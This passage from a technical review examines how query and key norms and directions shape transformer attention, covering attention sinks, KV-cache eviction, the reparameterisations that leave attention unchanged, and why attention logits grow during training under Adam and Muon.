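In the vast majority of heads examined, the cosine between the keys and the average query was typically negative. If the cosine is about −0.3 for all the ordinary keys in a head, doubling a key's length puts its average logit twice as far below zero. The longer the key, the lower its average logit, so deleting the tokens with the longest keys removes those with the lowest average logits. In a head where the cosine is typically positive, this rule would delete the wrong tokens.

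*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) also found that queries and keys in trained models are shifted apart along a common direction. It lists a proof of why training produces this arrangement as an open problem.

A key's norm doesn't reflect its angle to the query, so Godey and colleagues rank keys by their projection onto the main query direction, which they estimate once per head from sample texts. In most heads of Llama 3.2 1B, this projection correlated better than the key norm with the attention received. Llama 3.1 8B also retrieved hidden sentences more accurately with this ranking than with the norm when the cache was 64 times smaller.

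The correlation with key norm has other limits. Devoto and colleagues compared the attention lost by deleting the longest keys with the smallest possible loss. The difference was large in the first two layers and in some heads around layer 12, and by default they left the first two layers uncompressed. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that models follow instructions much less well with this method than with other eviction methods. One reason may be that a token with a low average logit can still have a high logit for the few queries that need it.

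### The first tokens in the Qwen trace

Measurements of Qwen2.5-7B seem to contradict the finding that sinks have short keys. Dehghankar and Asudeh plotted the mean key norm at each position and found that it was highest at the first few positions, where one would expect a sink.

But their plot averages over all layers and heads, and key norms vary far more between layers than between positions. Suppose the first token's key has norm 6 in 27 layers where the other keys have norm 12, and norm 900 in one layer where the others have norm 700. Averaged over the 28 layers, the first key has a norm of about 38 and the others about 37, even though the first key is half as long as the others in all layers but one.

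The key bias may allow a few layers to dominate the average. RoPE preserves the bias's length at every position, so the bias cannot produce the peak alone, and the content of the first tokens must also contribute.

Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary develop the enormous coordinates when placed first, so the model has the same mechanism as Llama. These coordinates appear around the fourth or fifth layer and disappear near the last layer, so this mechanism would not make the first key short in the first few layers.

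The two findings are therefore compatible, but this does not prove that Qwen's sinks have short keys. Dehghankar and Asudeh plotted the norms separately by layer and by position. Comparing the norm of the first token's key with the norms of the other keys in each head would show whether the sinks' keys are shorter.

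## What descriptions of attention by direction alone explain and miss

An attention sink gets its weight from the direction of its key, even though the key is short. Many descriptions of attention heads also rely on direction and leave out length. The simplest is a table of the cosine between every query and every key. Others project a head's queries and keys into one scatter plot, where each query should lie close to the keys it attends to. Researchers also look for aligned subspaces, which are directions in the queries and matching directions in the keys that together represent one feature of the tokens, such as their position.

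For a single query, the cosines rank the keys correctly as long as all the keys have the same norm. The top key's weight also depends on the norms, which the cosines don't measure.

Suppose two heads of dimension 64 process the same four tokens, and in both heads the query's cosines with the keys are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The query and keys all have norm 4 in head A and norm 12 in head B.

| Head | Logits | Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
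|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.413, 0.277, 0.186, 0.124 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| B | 7.2, 3.6, 0, −3.6 | 0.973, 0.027, 0.001, below 0.001 | 0.13 | 1.1 |

A heat map of the cosines would look the same for both heads, although head A averages over almost all the tokens and head B takes nearly all of its output from one token.

Real models reach both extremes. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) reports that the product of the query and key norms is of order 10⁻⁴ at standard initialisation. Two logits in the same row can then differ by at most about 0.0002, so attention is nearly uniform whatever the angles between queries and keys.

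*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* finds that most cosines between queries and keys in three 8-billion-parameter models are small when the sink is excluded. But the largest norms are often between 15 and 20, in heads of dimension 128. If the query and two keys all have norm 15, a difference of 0.2 between the keys' cosines with the query gives one token 53 times the weight of the other. With norms of 20, the same difference gives it about 1,200 times the weight.

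The study's theory uses both cosines and norms to limit how much attention one token can get. If all the cosines lie between a and b, and R² is the product of the largest query and key norms divided by √d_k, no token among n can get more than a fraction e^((b−a)R²)/n of the attention. For a cosine range of 0.6, which is about what the study's measurements suggest, and an R² of 20, the limit is roughly 160,000/n. Small cosines therefore don't show that attention is diffuse, because this limit stays above 1 and has no effect until the text is longer than about 160,000 tokens.

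### Three changes that leave attention the same

Attention logits depend on the norms of the queries and keys as well as the cosines between them, but neither the norms nor the cosines are fixed properties of a head. Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits in the same row, and three kinds of change to the queries and keys preserve those differences.

The first is the rescaling that makes query norms hard to compare between heads. Multiplying all the queries by a positive number c and dividing all the keys by c changes every norm but leaves every angle and logit unchanged.

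A change of basis can alter the angles too. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the inverse transpose of M. The dot products stay the same, because

(Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = q · k

The query (1, 1) and the key (1, 0) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of the queries by 10 and dividing that of the keys by 10 gives (1, 10) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.10. Rescaling the first coordinate in the same way instead gives (10, 1) and (0.1, 0), with a cosine of 0.995. The dot product is still 1 in both cases. Because a change of basis like this leaves the logit unchanged, it preserves the sign of the cosine, but only the sign.

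Adding the same vector to every key can change the cosines between the query and the keys, and even their signs, without changing the attention weights, because the softmax cancels the shift in the logits. For example, with the query (2, 0), the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot products as logits, the logits are 2 and 0 and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding (10, 10) to both keys turns them into (11, 10) and (10, 11). The logits become 22 and 20, so the weights stay the same, but the key norms rise from 1 to 14.9 and the cosines go from 1 and 0 to 0.74 and 0.67.

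A different shift reverses the order of the cosines. Adding (1, −1) to the original keys gives (2, −1) and (1, 0), with logits of 4 and 2 and the same weights as before. The second key now points along the query, with a cosine of 1, while the first has a cosine of 0.89 and still gets 88% of the attention. Cosines rank keys correctly when the key norms are equal, but whether the norms are equal depends on where the origin lies.

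Anyone with a head's recorded queries and keys can apply all three changes to them just before the dot product. The model's architecture determines whether different weights could have produced the changed vectors. In a head with neither RoPE nor QK-norm, adjusting W_Q and W_K can produce any rescaling or change of basis, and a key bias can produce the shift. Two such models can therefore behave identically but have very different norms and cosines. RoPE and QK-norm restrict which changes the weights can produce, as the table shows for QK-norm with RMSNorm.

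| Change | Norms | Cosines | Logits | Available with RoPE | Available with QK-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries times c, keys divided by c | Change | Same | Same | Yes | Only through the gains |
| Change of basis | Usually change | Can change, but keep their sign | Same | One scale and one rotation per coordinate pair | Rotations, reflections and some rescaling through the gains |
| One vector added to all keys | Change | Change | Shift equally within a row | No | No |

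With RoPE, a change of basis inside W_Q and W_K leaves attention unchanged only if it gives the same result whether applied before or after every rotation. Such a change can stretch and turn each pair of coordinates but cannot mix pairs, which leaves 64 free numbers in a head of dimension 64 instead of 4,096. Different pairs can still stretch by different factors, so the angles between queries and keys are not fully fixed. A constant key bias, like the one in Qwen2.5, also no longer cancels in the softmax.

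QK-norm makes the scale of W_Q and W_K irrelevant and gives all normalised vectors the same length. Apart from the gains, the only changes of basis that still leave attention scores unchanged are rotations and reflections, which preserve norms and angles. The gains allow some others, since doubling a coordinate's gain for the queries and halving it for the keys also leaves the scores unchanged. If RoPE follows, both coordinates of a pair need the same factor.

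Differences between logits in a row survive all of this, because the attention weights determine them:

s_ij − s_im = ln(a_ij / a_im)

The same holds for anything computed from these differences, such as the entropy of a row or the variance of its logits.

Meng and colleagues interpret a vector's norm as its importance and its direction as its meaning. This split also depends on the coordinates the head happened to end up with after training, because different sets of query and key vectors can produce the same attention scores. A measured norm or cosine can still be a reliable fact about what training produces, but a claim about how attention works should hold for every set of vectors that produces the same scores.

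*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) reports 36 training runs of small, character-level GPT-like models, with three depths and three kinds of initialisation. It tracks the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. During training, the queries spread over more dimensions and the keys over fewer. The queries had the higher participation ratio in all 54 layer trajectories.

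In a head without RoPE or QK-norm, a change of basis can spread the queries evenly over all dimensions and move the unevenness into the keys, or do the reverse, without changing the attention weights. The gap between the participation ratios of the queries and keys therefore describes the outcome of training and need not reflect anything about the attention pattern.

The study's interventions are more informative because they changed attention. Forcing the spread of the keys to shrink during training made attention sharper, and holding it at its initial level made attention softer. But the spread depends on both the lengths and the directions of the keys, so the interventions don't show which of them mattered.

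### Plotting queries and keys together

*AttentionViz* plots each head's queries and keys in one space, for many sentences or images at once. Without adjustment, the queries and keys sometimes formed separate clouds. In some models, such as GPT-2, their average norms could also differ so much that the queries formed a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. These mismatches made distance in the plot a poor guide to attention.

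The tool's designers used two of the freedoms to fix this. They shifted all the keys in a head so that queries and keys had the same average, and they multiplied the queries by c and the keys by 1/c. They chose the c that made distances best match dot products, giving most weight to pairs that lay close together. They then reduced the vectors to two or three dimensions with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP.

In joint embeddings built this way, distance was a good guide to the order of the dot products. The rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product, averaged across heads, was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 on one set of sentences, and −0.873 and −0.884 for two vision transformers. Euclidean distance generally did worse. The plots also revealed patterns that were confirmed by the attention in single examples. A spiral in BERT's third layer belonged to a head in which tokens attend to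 the next token, and one head of a vision transformer matched image patches by hue.

These correlations support the idea that direction indicates which pairs match. They don't measure sharpness, because multiplying every dot product by ten would make attention much more peaked without changing a rank correlation. The plots also use cosines computed with shifted keys, so a high correlation shows that a suitable origin exists, but not that cosines with the model's original keys rank those keys well.

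Projection loses more information still. One expert who tried the tool doubted whether the shapes could be trusted, because t-SNE and UMAP distort distances.

### The case for direction

*KeyDiff* uses direction alone to decide which cached tokens a language model can delete. It averages the keys in the cache and keeps those with the lowest cosine similarity to the average. The calculation doesn't use queries or the length of the key being judged.

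The argument starts from three observations about a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

1. The norms of most keys and queries cluster tightly around a typical value, so differences in norm matter less than differences in direction.
2. Most keys point roughly the same way as the mean key, and most queries roughly the same way as the mean query.
3. The mean key and the mean query have a negative cosine in every head.

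Most logits are therefore small or negative, and a head can raise a token's attention by turning its key away from the other keys and towards the queries. Consistent with this, tokens whose keys were less similar to the other keys received more attention. The rank correlation averaged 0.94 across layers and was about 0.90 or higher in each.

With room for 8,192 tokens in the cache, the method kept two Llama models within 0.04% of their full-cache results on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, though it had to remove only about 23% of the average prompt. With room for 6,144, the loss was at most 1.5%. Replacing the cosine with a dot product, which also depends on key length, made little difference at these sizes and lowered scores with smaller caches.

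The argument depends on queries and keys pointing in opposite directions on average, and this opposition is weak or absent in Qwen3 8B. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* measured the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in four layers of each of its three models. It ranged from −0.58 to −0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B and from −0.61 to −0.72 in Ministral 3 8B, but only from −0.15 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 uses QK-norm, although giving vectors equal lengths would not by itself stop their means from pointing in opposite directions.

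*KeyDiff* also offers a proof that an important key must align with the query. If the query has norm 1 and every key has a squared norm below M, a key with attention weight w among very many others must satisfy

cos(k, q) ≥ −ln(1 − w)/(2M) − 1

The requirement on direction is strict only when the vectors are short. For a weight of 0.99, the cosine must be at least 0.15 when M = 2, but only above −0.77 when M = 10. The proof sets the query's norm to 1, so the length of a real query has to be multiplied into the keys, which raises M. With an R² of 20, M would be about 400 and the bound would be −0.99, which excludes almost no directions.

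The empirical result is stronger than the proof, but it concerns which tokens receive more attention than others. Even if all the norms in a head were equal, their shared value would still determine whether the favoured token got 20% of the attention or 98%.

### Changing norms while holding directions fixed

If a model needed only the directions of its vectors, giving them the wrong lengths would do little harm. Tao and colleagues tested this by swapping norms between passages. They used three models of about 190 million parameters, one with standard attention, one with QK-norm and one with their own alternative to QK-norm. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, in nats, for the first two.

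| Norms exchanged | Standard attention | QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, all heads of a layer as one vector | 0.188 | 0.00012 |
| Keys, each head separately | 0.769 | 0.628 |
| Queries, each head separately | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Queries and keys, each head separately | 1.150 | 0.776 |

The first row seems to show that standard attention depends on key length and attention with QK-norm does not. But the QK-norm in this model normalises the keys of all 12 heads as one vector of 768 coordinates, which gives that vector nearly the same length for every token. Exchanging nearly equal lengths changes almost nothing, so an increase close to zero was bound to follow. (The 95% interval, from −0.00009 to 0.00033, includes zero.)

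The second row is the better test of whether directions suffice within a head. This kind of QK-norm fixes the total length across heads but lets a token have a long key in one head and a short key in another. Exchanging the lengths head by head raised the model's loss by 0.628 nats, which is 82% of the increase under standard attention and raises perplexity by 87%. The model with QK-norm therefore still relies heavily on differences in norm. A model that normalised each head separately would have much less room for such differences.

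*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* tested smaller changes to the norms in transformers trained to do addition. The normalisation layer before each head divides a token's whole vector by its length, so information that the head doesn't use can change the lengths of the head's queries and keys. For example, a token's type can change these lengths in a head that matches positions. The study imitated this interference by adding random noise to the norms.

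One paper counted how often concentrated attention switched to a different token under noise, which it calls circuit collapse. In the main model, about 1% of these attention distributions switched at 11% noise. Two variants reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5% noise.

Noise in the query norm alone cannot change which key scores highest, since it scales every score in the row by the same factor. Noise in the key norms can, if another key is close enough to the top one. When the keys have similar lengths and the top key points along the query, another key at a small angle θ (in radians) to the query overtakes it once its length grows by more than about θ²/2 relative to the top key's. A relative increase of 10% is enough for any key within about 25 degrees of the query.

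Concentrated attention thus tolerated fairly large errors in length, but the model as a whole was sensitive to small ones. Noise of only 1% on the norms of queries, keys and values in every layer lowered its accuracy by at least 10%. When the study added noise only to queries and keys, most of the damage came from heads with more diffuse attention. This fits the derivative of an attention weight a with respect to key length, which contains the factor a(1 − a) and so approaches zero as attention concentrates on one token. Diffuse heads may also be more common or more important in this model, and the study could not separate these explanations.

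The freedom to shift all keys by the same vector complicates both experiments. With the query (2, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and lengthening the second key by 10% doesn't change them because its logit is zero. Adding (10, 10) to both keys also leaves the weights unchanged. But lengthening the second key by 10% after this shift raises its logit from 20 to 22, equal to the first key's, and the weights become 0.5 each.

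The damage from a norm intervention therefore depends partly on how large a component the keys share. The damage is real, since the model's own weights produced those keys, but its size does not show how much information the norms carry about individual tokens.

### Decompositions that keep magnitude

A logit can also be split into meaningful parts without separating length from direction. Written in terms of the token vectors, the dot product is

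q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Rescaling and changes of basis leave the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, so a description based on it avoids two of the three freedoms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from this matrix and looks for subspaces of the token vectors that encode specific features. The matrix's rank is at most the head dimension, which limits how many independent directions one head can match.

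Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a feature-pair version at Anthropic. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a token's vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by an activation. If feature p has vector v_p and activation f_p, the dot product becomes

q_i · k_j = Σ_p Σ_r f_p(i) f_r(j) v_pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_r + terms for biases and approximation errors

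Each term pairs a feature of the reading token with a feature of the token being read, and the terms sum to the whole attention score. Because the terms include the activations, they reflect magnitude as well as direction. If all the reading token's activations doubled, along with the bias and error, every term would double and attention would become sharper, but cosine similarity would stay the same.

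The method was applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". In the heads responsible, the largest interactions had features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both the query and key sides. Removing that feature from the keys of these heads, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads, made the model predict generic aunt names instead. This supports the decomposition as an account of what the heads match, but it doesn't separate the effect of norm from that of direction, because removing a feature generally changes both the length and the direction of a key.

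The method is limited because it treats the normalisation layer as linear, and because RoPE makes the matrix between query and key depend on the tokens' positions. A more basic problem is that it explains individual scores, while attention weights depend on how the scores compare. A large positive term in one token's score doesn't change the weights if every other token's score contains the same term.

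Subtracting one token's terms from another's would address this for any chosen pair, since the differences, summed and divided by √d_k, equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' attention weights. Terms that are the same for all keys cancel, which also removes the effect of a constant key bias in a model without RoPE. Kamath and colleagues have the terms for all positions but no automatic way to find those that reduce attention to a competing token.

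In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to include the competition by fitting the attention weights themselves. Their method, QK diagonalization, converts queries and keys into paired features and lets each query feature interact only with its partner. It sums the resulting scores, applies the softmax and trains the features to reproduce the head's attention pattern. All three freedoms leave that pattern unchanged, so the target does not depend on the model's coordinates.

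The results were mixed. With the simplest kind of feature, it was hard to reproduce the attention patterns accurately using only a few features at a time. Nearly all of the contribution came from roughly a thousand induction features, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The other features added almost nothing, however many there were.

### Separating norm and direction in a small model

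The freedoms and the interventions suggest a way to measure the two effects separately in a model small enough to run many times.

1. Record the queries and keys of each head as they enter the dot product, after RoPE and any QK-norm, on a few hundred passages. Analyse the first token separately, because a sink can dominate the averages.

2. Remove the arbitrary choices. Subtract the head's mean key from all its keys. Then choose the matrix M that gives the queries and the keys the same matrix of average products between coordinates. If both sets of vectors span all the dimensions, this fixes every norm and angle, because any two such choices of M differ only by a rotation or reflection. The recomputed attention weights should match the originals up to rounding error.

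3. Give all the queries in a head one common norm and keep their directions. The order of the keys in each row can't change, so any increase in loss comes from sharpness. Choose the common norm so that the head's average entropy stays the same. Otherwise the test mixes the loss of differences between tokens with a general change of temperature, as probably happened when Fan and colleagues set all queries to unit length.

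4. Restore the queries and give all the keys one common norm, again matching the average entropy. Count the rows in which a different token comes first, which shows how often direction alone gets the ranking wrong. Record the change in loss as well.

5. Repeat the tests on the original vectors, without the adjustments in step 2. If the two sets of results disagree, the effect depends on the choice of coordinates, and neither figure describes attention as such.

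6. Make each change in one head at a time, first letting the later layers respond and then holding the attention weights of all other heads fixed. When Kamath and colleagues fixed the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

The same approach can show why a head's entropy changed during training. Record the vectors at an early and a late checkpoint on the same passages, and combine the norms of one with the directions of the other. Use the original vectors for this, since step 2 would choose different coordinates at each checkpoint and could hide an overall growth in norms. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

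| Entropy (nats) | Early directions | Late directions |
|---|---|---|
| Early norms | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Late norms | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Entropy fell by 2.0 nats in total. Switching to the late norms lowers it by 0.8 nats with the early directions and 0.6 with the late ones, an average of 0.7. The change in directions accounts for the other 1.3. If the two estimates for the norms had been far apart, norms and directions would have interacted strongly, and dividing the fall between them would mean little.

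## Why query and key norms grow during training

Queries and keys grow during training partly because long keys enlarge the gradient updates to queries, and long queries do the same for keys. Comparing two checkpoints can show how much of a fall in entropy comes from this growth, but not why the growth happens.

### Queries and keys amplify each other's updates

Let L be the training loss and g_ij its derivative with respect to the logit s_ij. Since the logit is q_i · k_j / √d_k, the chain rule gives

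∂L/∂q_i = Σ_j g_ij k_j / √d_k

∂L/∂k_j = Σ_i g_ij q_i / √d_k

The gradient on a query is a weighted sum of keys, and the gradient on a key is a weighted sum of queries. If all the keys double in length and the coefficients g_ij stay the same, every query gradient doubles. Govindarajan and colleagues call this cross-play. When training lengthens the key of a useful token, the queries that attend to it receive larger gradients, and as those queries grow, the gradient on the key grows too.

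The coefficients limit this feedback. If e_ij is the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention weight a_ij, then

g_ij = a_ij (e_ij − Σ_m a_im e_im)

The factor a_ij makes tokens that get little attention contribute little to the updates. The feedback therefore favours tokens that already have attention, even when their usefulness is a coincidence of the training data, as in Govindarajan and colleagues' toy task. The coefficients in a row sum to zero, so a vector shared by all the keys cancels out of the query gradient. As attention becomes nearly one-hot, the softmax passes back very little gradient, so the feedback weakens under plain gradient descent.

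Long vectors also make each update count for more. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write the change in a logit after a small step as

Δs_ij ≈ (q_i · Δk_j + Δq_i · k_j) / √d_k

In a head of dimension 64, moving a key by one unit in the direction of a query raises the logit by 1 if the query has norm 8, and by 10 if it has norm 80.

The attention logit depends on the product of W_Q and W_K, so if both matrices grow tenfold, the logits grow a hundredfold. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by only one matrix, so its output grows tenfold when that matrix does. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) suggests that this is why the attention logits are the first quantity in a transformer to become very large.

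### A difference that gradient flow conserves

Could one of the two matrices grow alone? Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, it can't grow far. In a head without RoPE or QK-norm, the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to this product. Without weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step, the matrices change at the rates

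dW_Q/dt = −W_K Gᵀ

dW_K/dt = −W_Q G

Both W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ then change at the same rate, −(W_K Gᵀ W_Qᵀ + W_Q G W_Kᵀ), so the difference

W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

stays constant throughout training. (Papers that write token vectors as rows have W_Qᵀ W_Q − W_Kᵀ W_K instead.)

Summing the diagonal shows that the difference between the sum of squared entries in W_Q and the sum in W_K stays constant. If the sums start at 100 for W_Q and 64 for W_K, and the sum for W_K later reaches 6,400, the sum for W_Q must be 6,436. The ratio of the matrices' Frobenius norms, which are the square roots of these sums, has then fallen from 1.25 to 1.003.

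The conservation law holds because multiplying all queries by c and dividing all keys by c leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in the direction of this rescaling. With RoPE, each pair of coordinates can still be rescaled this way, so gradient flow conserves the difference in squared entries for each pair, but not the whole matrix.

Real training follows the law only loosely. Each finite step changes the difference by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks the difference towards zero, which makes the two matrices closer in size. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, breaks the law because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

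### Why longer vectors lower the loss

The conserved difference would also allow both matrices to shrink together. What favours growth is the loss. Let u_j measure how much the value of token j helps a prediction, so that the loss falls as the attention-weighted average E[u] rises. From the derivative of the attention weights with respect to the inverse temperature β,

dE[u]/dβ = Cov(u, c)

where c_j is the score before β multiplies it and the covariance is under the attention weights. Sharper attention helps whenever higher-scoring tokens tend to be more useful. Once a head ranks the right key first, it can lower the loss by lengthening its vectors, without any improvement in the ranking.

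In the earlier example with four keys at cosines of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, suppose the first key is the right one and the loss is minus the logarithm of its weight. The loss is 0.99 at a query norm of 1, 0.49 at 3, 0.051 at 10 and 0.0025 at 20. It never reaches zero, so a longer query always reduces it further, but the reduction shrinks exponentially as the norm grows. If gradient flow acted on β directly, β would grow only as the logarithm of time.

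Mistakes put an end to this growth. When the wrong key ranks first, sharper attention raises the loss, and the cost keeps rising while the gain on correct cases fades. With two keys, a fixed score gap of 1 and a wrong ranking in a fraction ε of cases, the average loss is lowest at

β = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 4.6 for one mistake in a hundred and 9.2 for one in ten thousand. In this simple model, the loss rewards logit gaps of around ten, far below the logits in the thousands that some training runs produce.

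### Theories in which growth never stops

If a head makes no mistakes, nothing in the loss stops its query and key norms from growing. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, using a one-layer model with a fixed linear output layer and training only the attention weights. Each input has one best token, and the loss would be lowest if attention output that token alone. Attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens, so the loss approaches its minimum only as the best token's weight approaches 1, which requires the gaps between its logit and the others to grow without limit.

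They proved that, under certain assumptions about the tokens, no finite attention matrix has a zero gradient, and gradient descent drives the matrix's norm to infinity. The direction of the matrix can nevertheless settle. Let W combine the query and key matrices, and let z be the vector of the reading token. With a suitable start, W converges in direction to the solution of this problem:

minimise ||W|| subject to (x_best − x_t)ᵀ W z ≥ 1 for every other token t of every input

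The direction is that of a support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups by the widest possible margin, which here separates the best tokens from the rest. From other starting points, the direction may favor tokens that are better only than their closest competitors.

Training W_Q and W_K as separate matrices keeps the nuclear norm of their product small, whereas training a single combined matrix keeps the square root of its summed squared entries small. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved the nuclear-norm result for the best solutions under a gradually loosening limit on the norm. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) confirmed it for gradient flow, assuming that a suitable limiting direction exists. A small nuclear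 norm favours low rank, so the growth should concentrate in a few directions.

Language models are far from meeting the conditions of these theorems. A separating matrix exists for almost any dataset if the token vectors have at least n dimensions and at least T − 1, where n is the number of training examples and T is the number of tokens in an input. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 has token vectors of 7,168 dimensions and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Separation is possible without meeting this condition, but perfect separation seems unlikely with so many more training tokens than dimensions. For nonlinear output layers, Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that W has one component that grows and selects a set of tokens, and another that stays finite and sets the proportions among them. The norm of W could then grow without limit while attention kept some entropy.

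Their theorem with the linear layer covers a task that requires attention to a single token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves that attention can also concentrate when the task does not require it. The paper's model multiplies a matrix of values by the softmax of a vector of logits, and trains both the values and the logits. An average of many values could produce the same output as one value alone, but training changes each value in proportion to its attention weight. A token whose value is slightly more useful at the start gains attention, so its value improves fastest and the token gains still more attention.

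With a logistic loss and equal initial logits, they proved that the order of the tokens never changes and that the weights converge to one-hot. The guaranteed rate is slow, with the ratio of any other token's weight to the top token's falling at least as fast as the reciprocal of the logarithm of training time. The result depends on training the values and the logits together. Because the logits are free parameters and aren't computed from queries and keys, the result implies that the gaps between logits widen but doesn't show whether norms or angles would cause this.

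In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that the parameter norm of language models grows during training, including during the pretraining of Google's text model T5. They proved that a network whose weights keep growing approaches a "saturated" version of itself with discrete behaviour. In a saturated transformer, some heads focus on a few positions, while others average over the whole text. This fits the earlier result that entropy falls to ln m, not zero, if m keys tie for the top score.

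### Measurements of logit growth

Growing weights could raise the logits by turning queries and keys towards each other rather than by increasing their norms. Wortsman and colleagues checked this in small language models similar to GPT-2, with RoPE and no biases, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At high learning rates, models without QK-norm developed very large logits and their loss diverged. This happened at lower learning rates in larger models. The query and key norms rose as the logits grew, and their cosine similarity did not account for the growth.

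Closer alignment between queries and keys cannot by itself explain the most extreme logits. In a head of dimension 64, a logit of 10,000 requires the product of the query and key norms to be at least 80,000, or about 283 each if they are equal, compared with about 8 at initialisation. A rise in the logit from 1 to 5 could come from either closer alignment or larger norms, so telling which requires measuring them.

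Govindarajan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an unstable image classifier. With standard attention, the query norms rose together with the largest logits. When the researchers fixed the key norms, the query norms and largest logits stayed stable. This supports the idea of mutual feedback, although fixing the key norms also removes one of the two factors that can make the logits grow.

The reward for sharper softmax attention cannot fully explain the growth. When Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU, which does not make tokens compete for a fixed total of attention, the logits still grew until training became unstable.

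They also found that every run whose largest logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. After 2,000 steps, they measured this logit in the first layer, where it was typically largest. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to its growth with model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size they planned, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-norm, and it diverged as predicted. Its largest logit was also close to the value the curve predicted.

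One correct forecast is not enough to establish 10,000 as a universal threshold. Wortsman and colleagues tested the effect of logit size more directly by rescaling the queries and keys of a model with 10 million parameters to produce large logits. The model's loss began to worsen when its largest logit reached about 1,000. By 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model without attention, which predicted each token from the previous one.

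Later experience with larger models also suggests that training can become unstable before logits reach 10,000. In *Kimi K2*, Kimi Team (2025) trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active per token, and its largest logit quickly passed 1,000. They report that logits this large usually make training unstable, with spikes in the loss and occasional divergence. In *QK-Clip*, 苏剑林 (2025), one of the Kimi developers, adds that in lucky cases the only damage is a wasted attention head.

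### The role of the learning rate and the optimiser

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so the learning rate largely sets the size of its steps. Adam can therefore keep changing W_Q and W_K at nearly full speed after attention has become sharp and the gradients small. Over many steps in a consistent direction, the matrices grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the logits grow in proportion to the square of that number. 苏剑林 describes the growth in unstable runs as linear or faster.

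Even random steps increase the norm of a weight matrix on average, because a random step is nearly perpendicular to a matrix with many entries. Weights can therefore grow even when the growth does not reduce the loss. Wortsman and colleagues found that the size of a transformer block's outputs depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly on model size, which is consistent with growth driven by the optimiser.

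A wide matrix can also receive updates with a large spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* derives a lower bound for Adam. Suppose that each entry of a w × w gradient has mean μ and noise variance n². An idealised Adam update divides the mean by the root mean square, which gives μ/√(μ² + n²). If r is the average of n²/(μ² + n²) over all entries, the squared entries of the update sum to w²(1 − r). The squares of its singular values have the same sum, and there are at most w of them, so the largest singular value must be at least

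√w × √(1 − r)

When the noise is as strong as the mean, r is one half, and the bound is about 23 for a width of 1,024 and 45 for a width of 4,096. The learning rate multiplies this update, so at a fixed learning rate and noise level, wider models can take larger steps in the direction that affects the logits most.

Width is only part of the problem, however. Wortsman and colleagues tried μParam, a scheme that lowers the learning rate of each linear layer in proportion to its width. It kept the best learning rate nearly constant across model sizes, but the models still needed QK-norm at high learning rates. Making models deeper without widening them also made logit growth more frequent.

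The Kimi Team report that very large logits occur more often with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW. Muon replaces the update to each matrix with one whose singular values are all equal, so the update is equally large in many directions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that this helps models learn rare facts, mostly through the value, output and feed-forward matrices, and that using Muon for W_Q and W_K added little.

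Update size alone does not explain why Muon would raise the logits faster than Adam. The Kimi Team scales Muon's updates to match the typical entry size of Adam's, so both have roughly the same total of squared entries. For a given total, the spectral norm is smallest when all singular values are equal, as they roughly are in Muon's updates. The Kimi Team takes Adam's updates to be dominated by a few directions, so Adam's should have the larger spectral norm.

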